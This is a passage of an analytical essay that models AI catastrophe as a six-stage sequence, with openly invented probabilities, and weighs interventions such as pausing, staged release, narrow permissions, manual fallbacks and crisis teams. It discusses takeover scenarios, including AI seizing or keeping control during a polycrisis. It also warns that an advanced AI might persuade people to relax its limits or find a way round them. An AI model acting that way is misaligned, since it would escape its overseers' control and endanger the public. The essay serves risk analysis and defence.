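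*AI systems could keep control that they gained in the disorder.* Bales argues that a polycrisis would make it easier for them to gain it. AI systems working for powerful people might already hold much of the power in society, so they would need less ability to seize the rest. People would also be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. He cites the idea that the Spanish conquered South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in South America, so a single strike could capture more of it.

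Bales says that this strengthens existing arguments that AI could take over but does not replace them. The route still requires AI systems that seek power, can keep it, and can keep themselves running. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, so the blackouts and broken supply chains that weakened governments would weaken the AI systems too. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only after it has enough robots to do without them. An AI that took control earlier would depend on engineers who could refuse to work.

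AI systems could also keep control without seeking it. Bales, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks competition could push companies and armies to hand most decisions to AI. For this to last, everyone who took decisions back would have to remain at a competitive disadvantage, and governments would have to keep failing to agree on a common limit. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can take these decisions back as long as they keep the necessary expertise, authority and independent alternatives. A breakdown could restore some of these, because a bank whose AI agent stays off for four months has to train clerks again.

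## Which stages respond most to intervention

Each stage of the sequence makes the next one possible, so people could interrupt it at six points. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Chance, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| Fast capability gains | 70% |
| Wide deployment despite known faults | 80% |
| Costly dependence | 60% |
| A shock that spreads | 30% |
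| A failed response | 40% |
| Lasting damage | 10% |

The product is about 0.004, a 0.4 per cent chance of the whole sequence. Halving any one of the figures halves the product, whether that figure falls from 70 per cent to 35 or from 10 per cent to 5. The reference article *Defense in depth* gives this as a general rule for layers of defence whose chances of failure multiply. The product alone therefore doesn't show which stage responds most to intervention.

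The rule compares equal proportional cuts, but spending the same amount at each stage may not produce them. If that amount instead lowered any stage's figure by five percentage points, spending it on the last stage would halve the total, while spending it on the second would reduce the total by only a sixteenth. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

### What separates the stages

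One measure can affect several stages. Suppose slower progress halves the chance of fast gains and, by giving officials more time to prepare, halves the chance of a failed response. The total then falls to 0.001. These assumptions favour slower progress, since firms may also come to depend on mediocre AI.

Early measures also prevent harm that falls short of lasting damage, as the same invented figures show.

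| | Chance of a spreading shock | Chance that the response fails too | Chance of lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Halve dependence | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Halve failed responses | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Halve lasting damage | 10% | 4% | 0.2% |

Late measures have a different advantage: they also work against disasters that AI did not cause. Suppose pandemics, wars and other shocks have a 6 per cent chance of producing an equally bad crisis, with the same 10 per cent chance of lasting damage. Reserves that halve that 10 per cent lower the risk of lasting damage from AI by 0.2 percentage points and from everything else by 0.3. The total reduction of 0.5 points is two and a half times the reduction in AI risk alone.

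In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide protection into prevention, response and resilience. These layers respectively stop a catastrophe from starting, growing to a global scale and reaching everyone. They argue that all three layers matter, which is sensible advice for a whole society but of limited help to someone deciding where to spend a single budget.

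Measures also differ in who has to act and how long they take. The times here are rough judgements.

| Stage | Measure | Who has to act | Time before it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gains | Pacing of frontier development | Rival developers and governments | Weeks for a voluntary pause, years for a verified agreement |
| Deployment | Staged release, narrow permissions | Developers and their customers | Weeks |
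| Dependence | Manual fallbacks | Critical firms and their regulators | Months, if people still have the skills |
| Spreading shock | Diverse suppliers, coordinated patching, automatic halts | Firms, suppliers and regulators | Months to years |
| Failed response | Crisis channels, emergency teams | Governments | Months |
| Lasting damage | Reserves for recovery | Governments | Years |

### Pacing, and what a pause would stop

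Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI becomes more capable, and a pause is its extreme form. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that people use "pause" to mean very different things. It can mean that developers stop training bigger models, stop improving existing ones, stop all AI research, or stop only the research that makes models more capable. It can also mean that they stop expanding deployment or even switch off models already in use.

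Whether developers pause training or the expansion of deployment matters a great deal for the six stages. If they stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, progress slows while dependence continues to grow. Barak thinks such a pause could intensify commercial competition, because companies would try to win as many customers as possible before it ended. If developers keep training but stop expanding deployment, dependence stops growing, but the models that customers eventually receive will be much less familiar. In the pauses of 2026, developers mostly stopped training and kept selling existing models.

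Barak considers three reasons for a pause: safety research could catch up, society could adapt, and developers under less pressure might cut fewer corners. He finds the first most compelling. He doubts that governments would use the extra time well, and he thinks the effect on competition depends on the details. A pause would also be hard to verify. Inspectors might not be able to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a developer could disguise training as the ordinary running of a model. Very intrusive inspections could give inspectors too much power. A pause might also protect today's leading companies from challengers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that already had the bomb. Barak still wants research on verification and would keep a verified pause as an option.

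The case for a pause is strongest if a mistake with superintelligence could not be undone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates of the danger. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

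Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and a two-year pause lets researchers reduce it to 8 per cent. That reduction of two percentage points is five times the entire 0.4 per cent risk in the invented sequence. Most of it would come from preventing AI takeover, so the best argument for a pause depends only partly on preventing chaotic failure. But the estimates are personal judgements, and none of them shows how much two years of research would achieve. A pause would also delay AI's benefits, including any medical treatments it helps to find.

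### Staged release and narrow permissions

A staged release reveals more the longer it lasts. Suppose a new agent mishandles one payment in a million, and three banks that each process 200,000 payments a day try it before anyone else. The chance that at least one of them encounters the fault is 45 per cent in a day and almost 99 per cent in a week. Waiting the extra six days is well worth it if the update only adds features, but may be too long if the update closes a security hole that hackers already know about.

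Staged release works poorly against faults that appear only under rare conditions. Microsoft's network defect stayed hidden for more than three months after a rollout that took several weeks. A bank therefore also needs to limit what an agent can do when it fails in a way nobody foresaw.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose such limits in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They work at Apollo Research, as Hobbhahn does, and by "loss of control" they mean seriously harmful events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They found no agreement on which abilities would let an AI cause such an event, or at what level. So they concentrate on three things that people can control without settling that question:

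- the *deployment context*, meaning what the system is for and where it works;
- its *affordances*, meaning the tools and connections it has;
- its *permissions*, meaning what it may do with them.

An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a much safer context than one that helps to choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and is likely to spread because of complexity or lack of time. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. They propose checking in every context how a failure could spread to connected systems, and ruling out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

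Permissions limit how an agent can use its affordances. For example, an agent that can open a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish any. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the tools and permissions that its task requires. If the bank's agent can release at most $5 million an hour without a clerk's approval, and staff stop it within two hours of a fault, it can send at most $10 million to the wrong people. That maximum holds whether the cause is a bug, a hacker or misalignment, provided the agent cannot change its hourly limit.

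The main drawback of restricting an agent is that it becomes less useful. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push firms and governments to grant broader permissions. They also warn that a more advanced AI might persuade people to relax the limits or find a way round them.

Their longer-term argument is more pessimistic. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because ordinary malfunctions would still occur. They conclude that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control. But they model the paths without estimating their probabilities, and "eventually" leaves the timescale open, as it does in Perrow's theory. A yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent over a century, while a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent becomes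 only 1 per cent.

### Fallbacks and ways to contain a shock

Manual fallbacks reduce dependence. Keeping ten of the bank's clerks, for example, cut the cost of withdrawing its agent from $26 million to $7.5 million. Fallbacks can also help at later stages. If manual checks keep essential payments moving, regulators have days instead of hours to identify a fault. If fallbacks halve the chance of dependence and also lower the chance of a failed response from 40 to 30 per cent, the total probability falls from 0.4 to 0.15 per cent. That is close to the 0.1 per cent in the example of slower progress, and fallbacks don't require agreement from rival countries.

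Organisations can also revive an abandoned skill if they act while some people still have it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because cyberattacks could disable satellite navigation. But teaching a few lessons is much easier than keeping a whole payment department in practice. The main drawback of fallbacks is their recurring cost. A bank that pays it can lose customers to one that doesn't, so a regulator may have to require fallbacks and regular drills at every critical firm.

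A second supplier protects the bank if the first goes bankrupt or releases a bad update, but protects it less well against errors of judgement that both suppliers' models share. It also adds cost.

In coordinated patching, suppliers prepare a fix together and release it at the same time, so that attackers cannot learn of the flaw from the first company to fix it. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into internet addresses. Software makers worked on fixes in secret for months and released them on the same day in July. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details private for about a month, but they leaked after 13 days. AI that can work out a flaw from its fix would leave firms less time, so critical firms need to be ready to install the fix on the day of release.

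Automatic halts act faster than people can, as the futures market's five-second pause showed in 2010, but they also stop useful activity. Halting the bank's agent causes another outage unless the bank has clerks who can process wages and other urgent payments during the halt. Automatic halts and clerks are therefore more useful together than separately.

### Crisis teams and reserves

An emergency team helps governments understand the information they exchange through a crisis channel. It might include AI engineers, bankers and power-grid operators who already know each other and have permission to see the relevant records. Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect. These measures are cheap compared with the losses they might prevent. One reader of Hobbhahn's scenario, who had tried to set up an emergency response team a few years earlier, thought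 that about $1 million would be enough.

The value of a crisis response team is hard to judge because the team may wait years for a crisis. Exercises can show whether its members answer the phone and can get the records they need. They are less informative about whether a president or a rival government will believe the team's diagnosis.

Reserves for recovery include food, spare parts, cash and copies of essential records that people can read without the failed systems. The nearest evidence comes from *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different places could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, pandemics and large cyberattacks, but not AI. The factors that helped most often were geographic isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government and decentralisation. Australia did well against the widest range of catastrophes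 but would still need trade and international cooperation.

These factors can conflict. An isolated country may avoid a pandemic but struggle to import spare parts, and growing food in many places may cost more than buying it from the most efficient producers. Reserves offer little protection against a dictatorship or an AI that has taken power, since whoever is in charge can seize them. They help most when people are free to rebuild but lack the means to do so.

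### Whether to restrict access

Some measures lower one risk while raising another. Barak describes this as a choice between *control* and *distribution*. Control, such as reserving the best models for governments and trusted companies or keeping AI research secret, makes misuse harder. Distribution means giving many people access, which makes it harder for a small group to use AI to dominate everyone else.

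Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of catastrophic misuse from 4 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of a power grab from 2 to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one of them rises from about 6 to about 7 per cent, although a government that looked only at misuse would consider the restriction a success.

Barak wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. For cybersecurity he leans towards distributing AI widely, because a small hospital that cannot afford a security team could use an AI agent to install software fixes and watch its network. For biological weapons he accepts limits on what models will answer, but only to gain time. Freely available models keep improving, so governments need to use that time to screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster.

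Barak also wants the most advanced models to remain widely available, with strong monitoring. He argues that an enemy intelligence officer who risks only a refusal might as well try to misuse an American model, but one who fears that monitoring will expose the whole plot has a reason to stay away. Because monitoring conflicts with privacy, he proposes letting AI systems inspect the data under strict rules about what they may report. That could work, but it requires people to trust both the monitoring system and whoever writes its rules.

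Barak also argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security or for training its successor, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This argument is less convincing because a few vetted users inside a laboratory present different dangers from a billion unvetted members of the public, as Barak partly concedes. He also works for a company that sells access to its models.

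When millions of people use a model, they help reveal its faults, but they can also all come to depend on it. Governments could let anyone use a powerful model to write or check software, for example, but allow only firms with a tested fallback to connect it to a payment network. This would keep many of the benefits of wide access and limit dependence where it is most dangerous, though it would not stop someone from using the model to design a weapon.

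### Hobbhahn's one-year rule

Hobbhahn concludes that if AI progresses as fast as his scenario assumes, there is no time left to make the risk very low, and people can only reduce it along the way. He calls this "triage mode". He thinks a project without a clear route to an effect within a year is unlikely to succeed in both research and practice. He doesn't want everyone to adopt this one-year rule at once, but thinks more people should as the evidence for short timelines grows.

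Whether the rule is right depends on how soon the dangerous period arrives. A one-year project might cut the risk by 20 per cent and a three-year project by 50 per cent, but each is useless if the dangerous period starts before that project finishes.

| Chance each year that the dangerous period starts | Average reduction from the one-year project | Average reduction from the three-year project |
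|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 14% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% |

The one-year project is better only if the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is above about 37 per cent. Hobbhahn's rule therefore suits someone who expects transformative AI next year, but not someone who expects it in the 2030s.

A strict one-year rule can exclude useful work even when timelines are short. Someone who started helping the European Commission prepare for its enforcement powers over AI models in January 2025, when Hobbhahn wrote, would have waited 19 months for those powers to begin. The work would have failed the one-year rule but still finished before AI became transformative. This one case doesn't refute Hobbhahn, because his timetable put the critical changes in 2027 and later, and progress has sped up since he wrote.

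A better approach is to decide in advance what evidence would justify the rule. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying such changes to observable events, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Some models can reportedly already finish about a week's work, so the first event may happen soon.

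Several measures would pass the one-year rule anyway. A bank can restrict an agent's permissions and hold a switch-off drill within months, and a regulator can test whether critical firms have working fallbacks. These measures also help with ordinary software faults, so they are worthwhile even if AI progress slows. Dependence and the spread of shocks therefore look like the best places to start. Pacing could achieve more, because it affects several stages and reduces the risk of takeover, but it requires rivals to cooperate. Longer projects, including research on how to verify a pause, have to begin early because they take so long.

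Judgements about which stages respond most to intervention depend heavily on the kind of failure people expect. For example, having clerks who can keep paying wages would help during a breakdown but wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

No published study appears to rank these six stages by how well they respond to intervention. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found few methods for assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance. This shortage helps explain the lack of a ranking and makes it hard to decide which safeguards deserve priority.

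Nuclear engineers have better methods, such as the *event tree*, which starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The six-stage calculation is one path through such a tree. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used event trees to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident. But engineers can list most of a reactor's parts and the ways they fail, while a general-purpose AI works in too many settings for anyone to list most of the ways it could fail.

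Other research compares risks or policies instead of stages. Chin traces how several AI catastrophes could develop step by step and matches safeguards to types of risk, such as customer identity checks for deliberate misuse and investigations of past failures for accidents. The forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop in which forecasters and experts evaluated policies for reducing AI risk.

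*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. They expected practical safeguards to reduce the harm, but still put the chance above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five, including concentrated power as well as unemployment and inequality.

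The study counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and a sharp fall in share prices could cause such a loss without killing anyone. The risks must also overlap, because 18 independent risks with a 10 per cent chance each would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely within five years. The results are better evidence that experts expect serious risks to remain despite safeguards than they are of the size of those risks.

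*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding the events that would most change a forecast. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and chose a smaller set for eight superforecasters and 11 experts to study more closely.

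The study ranked questions by *value of information*, or how much an answer is likely to change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent. One event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 10 per cent. Another has a 30 per cent chance and would raise it to 2 per cent. Learning whether the first event happened would move the forecast by an average of 0.18 percentage points, because the event is unlikely. Learning whether the second happened would move it by an average of 0.6 points. The study's measure gives more weight to rare, large changes than this average does, but the second event still scores higher.

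The superforecasters initially put the risk of extinction at an average of 0.25 per cent, and the experts put it at 17 per cent. Among events that could happen by 2030, both groups still gave the highest average score to AI systems preventing many people from using their money, voting, travelling or going online. For later dates, the experts' top question was whether aligned AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. They gave this outcome a 6 per cent chance.

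The superforecasters' top question combines a shock with a failed response. This is only tentative evidence that those stages matter most, because McCaslin and colleagues ranked warning signs, not interventions, and did not require one event to cause the next. A failed response could be alarming because it reveals weak institutions, in which case a new emergency team might change little. Neither group was more worried on average by the prospect of rising corruption, spreading autocracy or a collapse in charitable giving. That is some evidence against the idea that institutional decline leads to extinction, but weaker evidence about other lasting damage.

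The rankings are also fragile. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and much of the top score for 2030 came from one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The evidence for the method is stronger. For events by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites.

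McCaslin and colleagues describe a further step, in which experts and forecasters would predict what different policies would cost and how much each would lower the risk. This would come closer to ranking the stages. They could estimate, for example, how much a yearly switch-off drill at the largest payment companies would reduce the chance of a three-week freeze. The first drills would soon show how long those companies need to restore manual payments.
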